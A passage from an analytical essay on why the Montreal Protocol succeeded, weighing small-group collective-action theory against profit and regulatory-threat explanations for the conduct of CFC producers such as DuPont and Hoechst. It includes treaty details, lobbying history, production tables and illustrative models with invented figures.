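The Soviet Union had CFC plants under construction, and a limit based on output in 1986 would have made them useless. Article 2 therefore let a country add the output of such plants to its 1986 figure if it had begun or contracted for them before 16 September 1987 and finished them by the end of 1990. The extra output could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per head. The concession was small. The Soviet Union had about 285 million people and used some 122,000 tonnes of CFCs, so the ceiling left room for roughly 20,000 tonnes more, less than 2 per cent of world production.

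The European Community wanted its members to comply jointly. The Protocol let them do so for consumption, so one member could use more if another used less. In return, all of them had to join. McDonald notes that the Community formally approved the Protocol only after every member had agreed to ratify it. The other parties therefore dealt with one bloc rather than twelve possible free riders.

Producers with plants in several countries benefited from a clause on "industrial rationalization", which allowed one country to transfer production rights to another. As output fell, some plants would produce too little to run economically. A multinational company could then close one of its plants and move the remaining production to its plant in another country. The number of companies mattered directly here, since the same company could give up production in one country and gain it in another.

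Japan had an unusual mix of CFC uses. Almost half of the CFCs its industry shipped in 1986 were CFC-113, which electronics makers used to clean circuit boards. A separate 50 per cent limit on each chemical would have badly hurt the electronics makers. The Protocol instead limits the weighted total of all five CFCs, and CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8 against 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12. By the shipment figures in McDonald, Japan could have met the 50 per cent cut without giving up any CFC-113 if it cut its other CFCs by about 87 per cent.

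These clauses are probably the best evidence that having few producers helped. Negotiators could identify four or five obstacles and remove each with little harm to the ozone layer. If fifty countries had each needed an exception, the exceptions might have cancelled out the cuts. But the clauses mostly show that it helped to have few producing countries, since only the transfer of production rights depended much on having few companies.

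A small number of important countries is also not enough by itself for a treaty to succeed. According to Libecap, China, the United States, India, Russia, Japan, Canada and the European Union together emit about three quarters of the world's greenhouse gases. Yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 failed to meet its aims. Harris, in *Collective Action on Climate Change*, uses Olson's theory to explain the failure of climate cooperation and cites the Montreal Protocol as a contrasting case. The number of countries can explain only part of the contrast. Greenhouse gases come from nearly every kind of production and consumption, so each of these governments would have to impose costs on most of its economy.

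### What the companies did together

After the treaty, CFC producers cooperated as small-group theory would predict. Any new chemical had to pass years of tests before companies could sell it widely, and the results would be useful to every company that planned to make it. In late 1987 and early 1988 the producers set up two joint programmes to share this work. The Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study examined what the substitutes would do in the environment, and the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing examined whether they were poisonous. Falkner counts thirteen CFC producers from around the world among the founding members and seventeen members by the mid-1990s.

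The thirteen producers were a large part of an industry in which about eighteen companies had made most of the output at the start of the decade. Thousands of foam makers and refrigeration firms probably could not have organized anything similar in a few months. By sharing the tests, the producers avoided paying for the same animal studies several times, and regulators got one body of evidence.

The companies cooperated only within narrow limits. Falkner describes testing as a "noncompetitive area" but the search for marketable substitutes as a fierce commercial battle. Kali-Chemie and ISC Chemicals did work together on substitutes for refrigeration and foam, and Atochem and Allied-Signal set up a joint research programme. Otherwise, the largest companies raced one another to build the first plants for producing substitutes.

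These programmes began after governments had signed the treaty, so they did not help to bring it about. They could have helped with the later decisions to tighten it, because governments were more willing to ban CFCs once they had reason to think the replacements were safe.

### Countries that made few or no CFCs

The most serious objection to the few-producers view is that a deal among producing countries could not protect the ozone layer for long. Other countries could build their own plants, and demand for refrigerators was growing in the developing world. Even the Protocol's Article 5 ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head would have let China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them, use about 570,000 tonnes a year during their ten-year delay. That is half of what the treaty's members had produced in 1986, and would have cancelled out the entire 50 per cent cut.

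Developing countries were also harder to persuade. Many of their governments saw ozone loss as a problem for fair-skinned people in the north and CFCs as a cheap way to keep food cold. Libecap reports that 86 per cent of the 22 developed countries at the Montreal talks signed the treaty, compared with 47 per cent of the 19 developing countries. Houser and Libecap count only six developing countries that signed. By 1989 just fourteen developing countries had ratified, and China and India had said they would stay out unless they received more money and technical help.

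Defenders of the view can reply that agreement could come in stages. A few large producers could make the first deal among themselves because they would gain from it even if nobody else joined for some years. The countries still outside the treaty in 1991 had used only about 7 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1986, so their free riding did little harm at first. The founding members could then use their combined influence to bring in the rest.

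They had two ways to do this. One was the ban on trade with outsiders, a serious threat because members made nearly all the world's CFCs. McDonald reports that by 1989, before the Multilateral Fund existed, Turkish officials were willing to sign and Malaysia's environment department was recommending ratification. Neither country is on the list of known CFC producers. This fits the idea that importers had the most to fear from the trade rules, though McDonald does not give either country's reasons.

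The other was money. In Houser and Libecap's model, a country joins if its net gain from the treaty plus any payment it receives is positive. Other member countries must fund these payments, so they sum to zero. As an invented example, suppose the founding members gain 60 from a wider treaty and a developing country would lose 5 by joining. A payment of 6 leaves the founders with 54 and the newcomer with 1. Such a payment is easier to raise from a few rich members, because each would lose noticeably if the deal failed.

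Neumayer cites a model by Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider in which countries that expect to be paid to join have a reason to stay out until they get an offer. China and India did hold out for more aid, and the Multilateral Fund provided it. By 2012, according to Libecap, China had received $930 million from the Fund and India $248 million, the two largest amounts out of about $2.8 billion.

Because production was concentrated, the founding members had real power over countries that had to import CFCs, but much less over China and India, which could make their own. The reply therefore works better for the importing countries than for those two.

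## The case that few producers made resistance stronger

Olson's theory also leads to the opposite prediction. For companies that sell CFCs, defeating a regulation is a collective good, because every producer can go on selling whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying. An industry with few producers should be able to organize against regulation more easily than one with many, and far more easily than the general public could organize in support of it.

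The American restrictions on aerosols show how uneven the stakes could be for industry and consumers. In May 1977 three federal agencies proposed to phase out CFCs in most spray cans. One of them, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, published EPA's estimate that the aerosol industry could lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Consumers could save $58 million to $240 million a year, because cans with other propellants typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. The totals are similar, but about 220 million Americans would share the savings, at most $1.09 each per year.

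Suppose DuPont's share of the loss was $20 million a year and a $10 million campaign could have stopped the ban (both figures are invented). DuPont would have gained by paying for the whole campaign itself, so *k* for the producers would have been 1. More than nine million consumers would each have had to give up a year's savings to match it. The ban was also expected to reduce skin cancers, but that benefit was years away and nobody could tell who would receive it.

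### Epstein and colleagues' test

Epstein and colleagues examined this prediction when they coded the ozone case for a database with about 200 variables on how people manage shared resources and pollution. The researchers separately assessed published studies of the Protocol, then agreed on a value for each variable. They did this for two periods, 1977 to 1988 and 1989 to 2012, to compare conditions before and after the Protocol took effect.

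For the earlier period, they compared producers and governments as groups that might organize:

| Attribute | Producers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Size of group | Large, but few major members | Large |
| Differences in interests | Low | High |
| Privileged members | Yes | Yes |

On these measures, the producers were better placed to fight a treaty than governments were to agree on one. According to Epstein and colleagues, theory would generally predict that the producers could defeat regulation, either together or through lobbying by a large company such as DuPont. Yet governments did agree. The researchers call this surprising and conclude that the attributes of the actors are "at best, part of a more complex story".

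They then looked at what changed between the two periods. By the second period, substitutes and a scientific consensus had emerged, and economic dependence on the chemicals had fallen from high to low. They do not list industry concentration among the changes, and a condition that stayed the same cannot by itself explain why resistance gave way.

In their conclusion, though, Epstein and colleagues argue that concentration helped the treaty, because having few producers in a few countries created a privileged group and so made a global problem more manageable. This is hard to reconcile with their prediction that the producers would win. Both claims can be true only if a small group's strength can help either side.

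The method used by Epstein and colleagues cannot settle whether concentrated production helped the supporters or the opponents of regulation. They acknowledge that their coding reduces political power to a three-point scale, and that tracing events step by step may be better suited to questions about a particular case. Their earlier period also includes both DuPont's change of position in 1986 and the signing of the treaty in 1987, so comparing the periods cannot show whether the conditions they credit came before or after the agreement.

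### The producers' campaign in the 1970s

CFC producers organized before there was any regulation to fight. In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, DuPont invited the world's manufacturers to discuss what happened to their chemicals after release. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how 19 companies then formed a research panel, which eventually spent at least $20 million. About 19 companies made CFCs outside the Soviet bloc and India, so nearly the whole industry probably took part.

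This fits small-group theory well, but the panel did more than delay regulation. Andersen and colleagues say that its funding was important to investigating the Antarctic ozone hole. The industry also kept reliable records of its output, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that these records helped DuPont's scientists conclude in 1986 that growing production would deplete the ozone layer.

After 1974 DuPont mainly asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for research results, and it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned about the cost of acting early. A company spokesman said CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. DuPont presented itself in public as open-minded, but *Du Pont*, a pamphlet by the campaign group Greenpeace, cites a July 1975 trade magazine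 in which the company's chairman called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish".

CFC plants needed few workers, so most of those 200,000 people must have worked for DuPont's customers. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) show how producers and customers worked together at an April hearing on a bill to ban aerosol cans from 1980. DuPont's representative said that studies would answer the scientific question by the end of 1977, and that a ban in Nevada would have no effect because the state released only a sixteenth of one per cent of the world's total. Almost any state, and most countries, could have made the same argument. A packaging plant with about 35 employees then said that the bill would put it out of business. A freight association, air-conditioning contractors and the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce also objected.

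The producers were few enough to plan a campaign together, and DuPont provided the scientific argument. But much of their political influence came from jobs in user industries, which were made up of many local businesses rather than a few large firms.

Part of the campaign targeted scientists personally. Andersen and colleagues write that the aerosol industry blacklisted and attacked scientists, with one trade magazine suggesting that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. *Clean Air Warrior*, the Natural Resources Defense Council's interview with one of its lawyers, says that industry hired people to investigate the two chemists. The council is an environmental group that fought the companies.

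### How the producers lost the aerosol market

This effort failed to save the producers' largest market. In March 1978, less than four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, federal agencies ordered an end to most CFC aerosols. This happened even though conditions were close to ideal for collective action under small-group theory. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States in the late 1970s, and DuPont was by far the largest.

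The companies that filled spray cans had begun to stop using CFCs well before that. In 1975 SC Johnson (also known as Johnson Wax) announced it would stop using them in its aerosols. According to SC Johnson's own history, an industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study. Gillette and other consumer-goods companies followed, and some advertised against products that still contained CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that these decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

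The fall in demand was large. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), aerosols released about 232,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1973 and about 136,000 tonnes in 1977, a drop of 41 per cent, although producers could legally keep making CFCs for spray cans until October 1978. Part of the drop probably came from companies that switched early because they expected a ban, not from consumer pressure. Oregon had already passed a ban, and in 1975 a federal task force had recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. But S.C. Johnson switched before the federal agencies had proposed anything.

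The producers could not stop this because their customers had different interests. A company that made hair spray could switch to propane or butane, which cost less than CFCs, and go on selling hair spray, while the CFC producer lost the sale. The five producers could agree on what to tell Congress, but they could not force anyone to buy CFCs. Customers who had already switched had much less reason to lobby for CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the market moved too quickly for DuPont to bring out a less harmful propellant of its own.

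Switching away from CFCs was not always good for business. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter interviewed European producers and users for a chapter in Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982). They report that S.C. Johnson's market share in Britain fell from 8 to 7 per cent in the year after it changed its products. A British competitor could reasonably have decided to wait.

### Why American controls stalled after 1980

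In April 1980 EPA tried to go further. Blum's *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1980) announced that the agency planned to cap American production at its 1979 level of about 250,000 tonnes. EPA cited a National Academy of Sciences estimate that emissions at the 1977 rate would eventually reduce stratospheric ozone by 16 per cent. It also envisioned an eventual ban. DuPont helped other producers and users set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the plan, and the cap never took effect.

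Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the Alliance was needed for this outcome, although it looks like a victory for a well-organized industry. Public interest had faded once CFCs disappeared from most spray cans. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little sympathy for wider regulation. The scientific case also weakened, as Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 put the likely ozone loss at only 2 to 4 per cent.

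DuPont later gave a similar explanation of its own conduct. In September 1986, it said it had opposed further rules because any damage would be gradual, research would soon provide answers, and world production had stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. The company had an obvious interest in making its opposition look reasonable. Its forecasts about the research were also poor. In 1975 it had promised Nevada an answer within three years, but by 1986 it thought some of the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. Still, regardless of lobbying, a government that believed the estimates of 1982 and 1983 had much less reason to act than one that believed the estimate of 1979.

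Lower estimates of ozone depletion, a government less sympathetic to regulation, public indifference and an active lobby all favoured delay at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the American record how much the lobby contributed.

### Britain and France before the treaty

Western Europe offers better evidence that a few producers could delay controls, because opposition there continued after the discovery of the ozone hole revived the case for action.

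The Community did have a policy. Besides freezing capacity, a decision of March 1980, cited in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1981)734* (1981), required a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use from the 1976 level by the end of 1981. This asked little of producers. Aerosol use had already fallen by 23 per cent in 1979, and the plants had plenty of idle capacity. Figures in the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1985) show how little total output changed:

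| CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the Community, thousand tonnes | 1976 | 1984 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in aerosols | 176.9 | 114.7 | −35% |
| Use in foam | 42.2 | 69.4 | +65% |
| Exports | 83.6 | 103.4 | +24% |
| Production, including imports | 326.4 | 310.2 | −5% |

Over the same years, production of CFC-113 and CFC-114, which the policy did not cap, more than doubled, from 23,500 to 53,600 tonnes. Including them turns the 5 per cent fall into a rise of about 4 per cent, though the 1984 figures include Greece and the 1976 figures do not.

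The producers supplied these figures to the Commission. Because production was so concentrated, nobody published separate national figures, and officials depended on data from the industry they were considering regulating. The Commission had promised a full review of its policy by the end of 1985, but that November it postponed the review to late 1986, saying that new scientific assessments were not ready.

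The companies were also close to the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the Community based its position largely on data and arguments from a few companies, including ICI, Atochem and Hoechst, and that company executives often served on official delegations (Benedick 2005). He added that the Americans came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick represented the other side in these talks and may have exaggerated the companies' influence, but the letterhead is a specific detail, which is harder to exaggerate. Falkner reports that Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

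British companies were no more cooperative. Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as obstructive and slow to accept the science even after governments had signed the Protocol. They also note that European aerosol companies denied having alternatives while exporting CFC-free cans to the United States. Hansard records a British minister saying in March 1988 that officials kept "in close touch" with both of the country's CFC producers. The remark shows how easily two companies can get a ministry's attention, although it concerned work on substitutes after the treaty and is not evidence of obstruction.

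Concentration alone does not explain where resistance was strongest. American production was more concentrated than European, yet American producers lost the aerosol market in 1978 and dropped their opposition to global limits in 1986, before the Europeans did. The German case does not fit the explanation that European resistance was stronger because companies lobbied national governments that each faced only one or two producers. West Germany had two producers, including Hoechst, which had the largest capacity in the Community, yet German industry agreed with its government in 1977 to cut CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent by the end of 1979, two years before the Community's deadline.

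The interviews in Siebert's book suggest more ordinary reasons for the British and French position. British aerosol sales were growing, especially exports. The law there also required household propane and butane to have a smell, which made them hard to use in perfumed products. In France, perfumes and colognes were the strongest part of the aerosol market. Makers who switched to propane or butane had to add alcohol to make the spray less flammable, and France taxed alcohol heavily. Even so, the largest French aerosol producer was rumoured to have new formulas ready.

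### What an industry wants and how well it pursues it

The two views differ on whether having few producers determines an industry's goals or only its ability to pursue them. The evidence favours the second answer. DuPont fought controls in 1975 and 1980 but supported a global limit in 1986, although it dominated a concentrated American industry in all three years.

The 1980 cap is a particularly good test because concentrated producers might have been expected to welcome it. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, studied a similar cap at the 1980 level for the research organization RAND. They estimated that it would cost the American economy at most $342 million over the decade, and that higher prices would transfer wealth away from the industries that used CFCs and those industries' customers. Producers could have kept some of that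 money if EPA had given them the right to make the capped amount, but they still joined the industries that used CFCs in opposing the cap. One plausible reason is that they feared an eventual ban, since DuPont had no substitutes it could sell at a profit. If so, what the producers expected to sell after CFCs mattered more than how many of them there were.

Having few producers may also have made the opposition easier to break. Falkner writes that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front when it changed its position. In an industry of fifty equal companies, one company's change of mind would hardly have weakened the opposition.

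## The case that expected profit mattered more than numbers

A ban can raise a manufacturer's profits if it forces customers to replace a cheap product with a more expensive one. Some writers on the Montreal Protocol think the prospect of higher profits, rather than the small number of producers, explains why DuPont in 1986 stopped opposing limits on CFCs.

Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, distinguish two situations by who gains from a rule and who pays for it. In an "Olsonian" situation, named after Mancur Olson, a few companies pay for a benefit that many people share. The companies fight the rule harder than the public defends it, so the rule is unstable. In a "Stiglerian" situation, named after the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation mostly results from companies' pursuit of profit, the regulated companies benefit and many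 people share the cost. The companies lobby for the rule and nobody else has much reason to fight it, so it tends to last. Oye and Maxwell add that governments can give companies in an Olsonian situation a similar reason to accept the rule by compensating them.

Maxwell and Briscoe give reasons to call the CFC case Stiglerian, though they do not use the word. A few large chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements, while the extra cost would be spread thinly over the many industries that used CFCs. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a $500 refrigerator contains 0.2 kilograms of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram. A substitute at ten times the price would add $2.70, or about 0.5 per cent, to the cost of the refrigerator. Refrigerator makers cared more about having time to redesign their products than about the price of the chemical.

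In the 1970s the same industry had been in the situation Olson described. The aerosol restrictions took away the American producers' largest market and left them with nothing to sell in its place. Anyone who argues that expected profit mattered more than numbers therefore has to show what had changed by 1986.

### DuPont's decisions up to 1988

The loss of the aerosol market left DuPont with a mediocre CFC business. Maxwell and Briscoe put the American producers' loss at about 20 per cent of the world market. Unused capacity kept prices flat, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. It cut manufacturing costs, but not enough to restore its margins. By 1987, according to Falkner, CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of the company's revenue. They were still a reliable source of profit, though less profitable than DuPont's average product.

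Falkner reports that DuPont had already spent some $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. The best candidates were close chemical relatives of CFCs. Replacing one chlorine atom in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone because most of what is released breaks down before reaching the stratosphere. Replacing both chlorine atoms gives a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine. DuPont judged the candidates either too toxic or too costly. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". In the early 1980s, with no new regulation expected, DuPont stopped funding the work.

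In June 1986 two DuPont employees reviewed the science again. Joe Steed was environmental manager of the division that made Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, and Mac McFarland was an atmospheric scientist. They combined models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 WMO report with industry production records, which showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the earlier fall in aerosol use. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. The company's internal assessment was that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

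DuPont first worked through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to win over the industries that bought CFCs. It waited until the Alliance had publicly changed its position, then announced its own support for a global limit that September. Steed also tried to persuade other producers. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and agreed only to a limit that left room for some growth.

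Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the producers understood a cap at existing output as the first step towards replacing CFCs. A car maker planning its next air conditioner would hesitate to design it around a chemical that might become scarce. But DuPont wanted the transition to take 20 to 30 years, while EPA and environmental groups wanted 10. DuPont eventually backed the Protocol's 50 per cent cut, on condition that American negotiators prevented the treaty from giving European producers an advantage.

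DuPont's second change came in March 1988. Early that month, the company's chairman refused a request to stop making CFCs, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline, *Additional Dates of Interest*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and within days the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It gave no timetable at first, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted, but later set a goal of 2000.

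### How selling less could earn more

Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected the new chemicals to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Andersen and colleagues report that in 1987 a team of experts working for EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost 3 to 5 times as much as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. The producers' expected multiple would put the price between $6.50 and $17.50 a kilogram.

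DuPont expected to sell less, because some customers would switch to other products and others would recycle. It could still earn more if prices rose enough. In a hypothetical example, a company loses 70 per cent of its volume but sells the rest at 7 times the old price if it has few rivals, or at a little over 5 times if it has many.

| Invented company | CFCs | Substitute, few rivals | Substitute, many rivals |
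|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, thousand tonnes | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Price per kilogram | $1.50 | $10.50 | $8.00 |
| Revenue, $ million | 150 | 315 | 240 |
| Running costs, $ million | 140 | 210 | 210 |
| New plant and research, $ million a year | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Profit, $ million | 10 | 45 | −30 |

Revenue rises if the ratio of the new price to the old, multiplied by the share of volume the company keeps, is greater than 1. At 5 times the old price, the company has to keep more than a fifth of its volume, and at 10 times, more than a tenth. Profit is less certain. In the last column, the company loses money even though its revenue is 60 per cent higher than it was from CFCs.

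The expected profit from substitutes depended on a law restricting CFCs. As long as customers could buy CFCs for $1.50, hardly anyone would pay $10.50 for a substitute. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites Oye and Maxwell for the point that substitutes were worth developing only with an assured market of customers who had to switch.

Once DuPont expected such a market, it spent heavily. Its research budget for substitutes was over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, which Falkner calls the largest effort of the late 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the world CFC market at $2.7 billion a year. If DuPont had a quarter of it, the 1989 budget was about 7 per cent of its CFC sales, a lot to spend on replacing a bulk chemical. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a, the leading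 substitute for refrigeration, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

Producers could also profit from the old chemicals while the cap kept them scarce. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported an EPA projection that five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the Protocol and the shortages that followed. Congress took part of this gain in 1990 with a tax on CFCs. The tax started at $1.37 a pound (about $3 a kilogram), roughly twice what CFCs had cost in 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe count it among the measures that hurt DuPont, but it also helped DuPont sell the replacements by making CFCs more expensive.

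The profit explanation depends on what managers expected in the late 1980s, so low actual profits would not count against it. Many users bypassed the producers' substitutes, and Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15 per cent of applications that had once used ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs and similar compounds. If volumes fell in the same proportion, a price 5 times higher would not have been enough to maintain revenue.

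### Winners and losers among the producers

Some CFC producers could not hope to sell substitutes, because the new chemicals needed complex processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the large producers as joint winners from the treaty and the small ones, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. The two Indian producers' combined output in 1981 was worth about $2 million at 1987 prices, less than a twentieth of DuPont's research budget for 1989.

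At the other extreme, CFCs contributed only 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's turnover of about DM 40 billion, or roughly DM 200 million a year. According to Falkner, the company was also moving from low-profit bulk chemicals to more profitable specialized ones. In December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut, Hoechst accepted a phase-out by 1999. In April 1989 it brought the date forward to 1995. Solvay, the owner of Kali-Chemie and Germany's only other producer, adopted the same target. Hoechst completed its phase-out in 1994, before any other chemical company.

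A company's market share is a poor guide to how hard it will resist CFC controls. Hoechst was among the world's biggest CFC producers, but it could have closed its CFC business with little effect on its accounts. A much smaller company that made little besides CFCs would have had far more to lose.

In *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, Grey (2017) models how such differences can lead a polluter to lobby for regulation. Two identical companies share a market, and each can pay for a clean technology or keep its dirty one. The government then sets a tax of *t* on each unit of pollution, and the companies can lobby over the rate. In the simplest case, total sales are fixed at 1, a company that makes *x* units has costs of *x*²/4, and neither company can influence the price. If only one company goes clean, it sells ½ + *t* and its rival sells ½ − *t*. Each company's profit is a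 quarter of the square of its sales, before subtracting what the clean company paid for its technology.

With no tax, both companies sell 0.5 and earn 0.0625, so a company gains nothing by going clean. With a tax of 0.2, the clean company sells 0.7 and earns 0.1225, while its rival sells 0.3 and earns 0.0225. If neither goes clean, both pass the tax on to their customers and still earn 0.0625. With the tax, the clean technology is therefore worth 0.06 to the first company to buy it. A company that can win a high tax by lobbying may invest when it otherwise would not, and its support may allow the government to act.

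Grey finds that versions of these results hold for any number of companies, which then form a clean camp and a dirty camp. In the model, the results depend on some companies gaining from the rule at the expense of others. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* similarly interprets DuPont's conduct as support for rules that would raise its rivals' costs.

The history fits the model only loosely. Grey dates DuPont's change of position to March 1988, six months after governments had signed the Protocol, so lobbying that began then cannot explain the original treaty. Grey also quotes a DuPont director, Joseph Glass, on the "tremendous market potential" of a $3 billion market when regulation was about to eliminate 70 per cent of it. The remark probably dates from after 1987, because the Protocol first required only a 50 per cent cut, so it is weak evidence of what managers thought in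 1986. In the model, the company also buys the clean technology before it lobbies, whereas DuPont had abandoned its research years earlier.

### Whether DuPont had a substitute ready

DeSombre rejects a popular version of the profit explanation, in which DuPont supported the treaty because it already had a replacement for CFCs. DeSombre's reason is that DuPont resumed its research only in 1986, after the Vienna Convention and with talks on a protocol under way. DeSombre also concludes that the companies really had stopped developing substitutes, rather than continuing in secret while playing them down in public.

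In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested the same idea with patents. She listed 14 chemicals that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and counted the American patents and scientific articles mentioning them. Few appeared before 1987, and the number was not rising. To allow for general trends in chemistry, she compared these chemicals with a group of industrial air pollutants that had similar uses but did not affect ozone. Relative to that group, patents mentioning the substitutes increased by about 400 per cent after the Protocol. A second method, which weighted the pollutants to match the substitutes more closely, gave an increase of about 135 per cent.

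The timing of the patents matters more here than their number. The count climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market, and the count would have jumped in 1987 or 1988. Dugoua thinks it unlikely that companies kept processes secret without patenting them, because secrets were hard to keep in this field and any delay risked letting a competitor patent first.

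The candidate substitutes were already known. Chemists had patented some in the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was in large-scale production. But companies lacked a cheap way to make most of the others, evidence that they were safe, and equipment that could use them. DuPont had a head start on these problems because of its earlier research, but it did not have a finished product.

A more extreme theory, which Andersen and colleagues attribute to sceptics of the science, is that producers invented the ozone problem because their CFC patents were expiring. DuPont's managers told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. The dates support them, because companies had sold CFC-12 since 1931 and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original patents would have expired around 1950.

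DuPont's research still followed expected profit. The company stopped looking for substitutes when new laws seemed unlikely and started again when they seemed likely. But the prospect of regulation created the prospect of profit, so expected profit can explain how DuPont responded to the threat of regulation but not where that threat came from.

### The law, the science and the company's reputation

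The threat of stricter American law probably best explains the September 1986 decision. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and Alliance director Kevin Fay believed strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DeSombre adds that American companies did not want to face costly rules that their foreign competitors escaped.

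Because the United States might tighten its own rules anyway, DuPont could support a treaty even if it expected to lose from it. Suppose the company would earn 10 with no new rules, 2 if only the United States acted, and 6 under a treaty that also bound its rivals (these figures are also invented). If *p* is the chance that American law will tighten without a treaty, DuPont can expect to earn 10 − 8*p* without one. It does better with the treaty whenever *p* is above one half, even though it earns 4 less than it would with no new rules.

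DuPont's behaviour in 1986 and 1987 looks more like this than like a company eager for a more profitable market. It asked for a slow transition and still said publicly that the science justified limiting output but not cutting it immediately. UNEP's *Workshop on control of CFCs* (1986) also includes a forecast that producers would lose money from controls temporarily, though perhaps for several years. Falkner takes a similar view of the whole period. The CFC producers fought regulation for over a decade, gave up a profitable niche and paid heavily to replace it, so the treaty was at best their second choice.

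By 1991 DuPont had committed itself to CFC substitutes, and every year that CFCs stayed on sale delayed the return on its investment. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont executives took the latest scientific findings to the head of EPA that year and urged a faster timetable. The Stiglerian label suits the tightening of the treaty better than its signing, because DuPont accepted the first limit mainly to avoid something worse, but stood to gain from a complete ban once it had invested in substitutes.

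DuPont said science decided the matter. Dwight Bedsole, a company spokesman, told Congress about the days before the March 1988 phase-out announcement: "Not one time that week did anyone discuss" the financial effect. This may well be true. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that managers had already seen in 1986 that the company's future lay with substitutes, so they had little need to review the finances again. Mike Harris of ICI was not surprised by the announcement and said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

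The science does explain the timing of DuPont's decision. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings in the three weeks between the chairman's refusal and the phase-out announcement, and the likely profit on HFC-134a cannot have changed much in that time. But the findings did not force the decision. Falkner notes that DuPont could have kept defending the 50 per cent cut as a reasonable compromise, as most user industries did. DuPont's managers also knew that the findings made tighter rules more likely, so the science affected the company's commercial prospects too.

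Public reputation mattered most in deciding who would move first. Malloy, a DuPont vice-president, argued in March 1988 that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted the company to get most of the credit. For Hoechst, CFC sales worth 0.5 per cent of turnover did not justify years of bad publicity. But Hoechst set its 1995 phase-out date before the Greenpeace campaign against it peaked in the summer of 1989, when activists climbed cranes at its Frankfurt plant. Reputation was probably a stronger motive because CFCs earned these companies so little, whereas withdrawal would have cost a company that depended on CFCs much more.

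DuPont's position on HCFCs offers another way to compare these motives. HCFCs also destroy ozone, though less of it, and DuPont planned to use them to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs. While supporting a ban on CFCs, it fought limits on HCFCs. In 1990 Bedsole warned Congress to be "sceptical" of claims that other technologies could replace them in every use. Congress still adopted an eventual ban on HCFC-22. By 1991 DuPont had accepted controls on the most harmful HCFCs, but not on those it considered essential to the transition.

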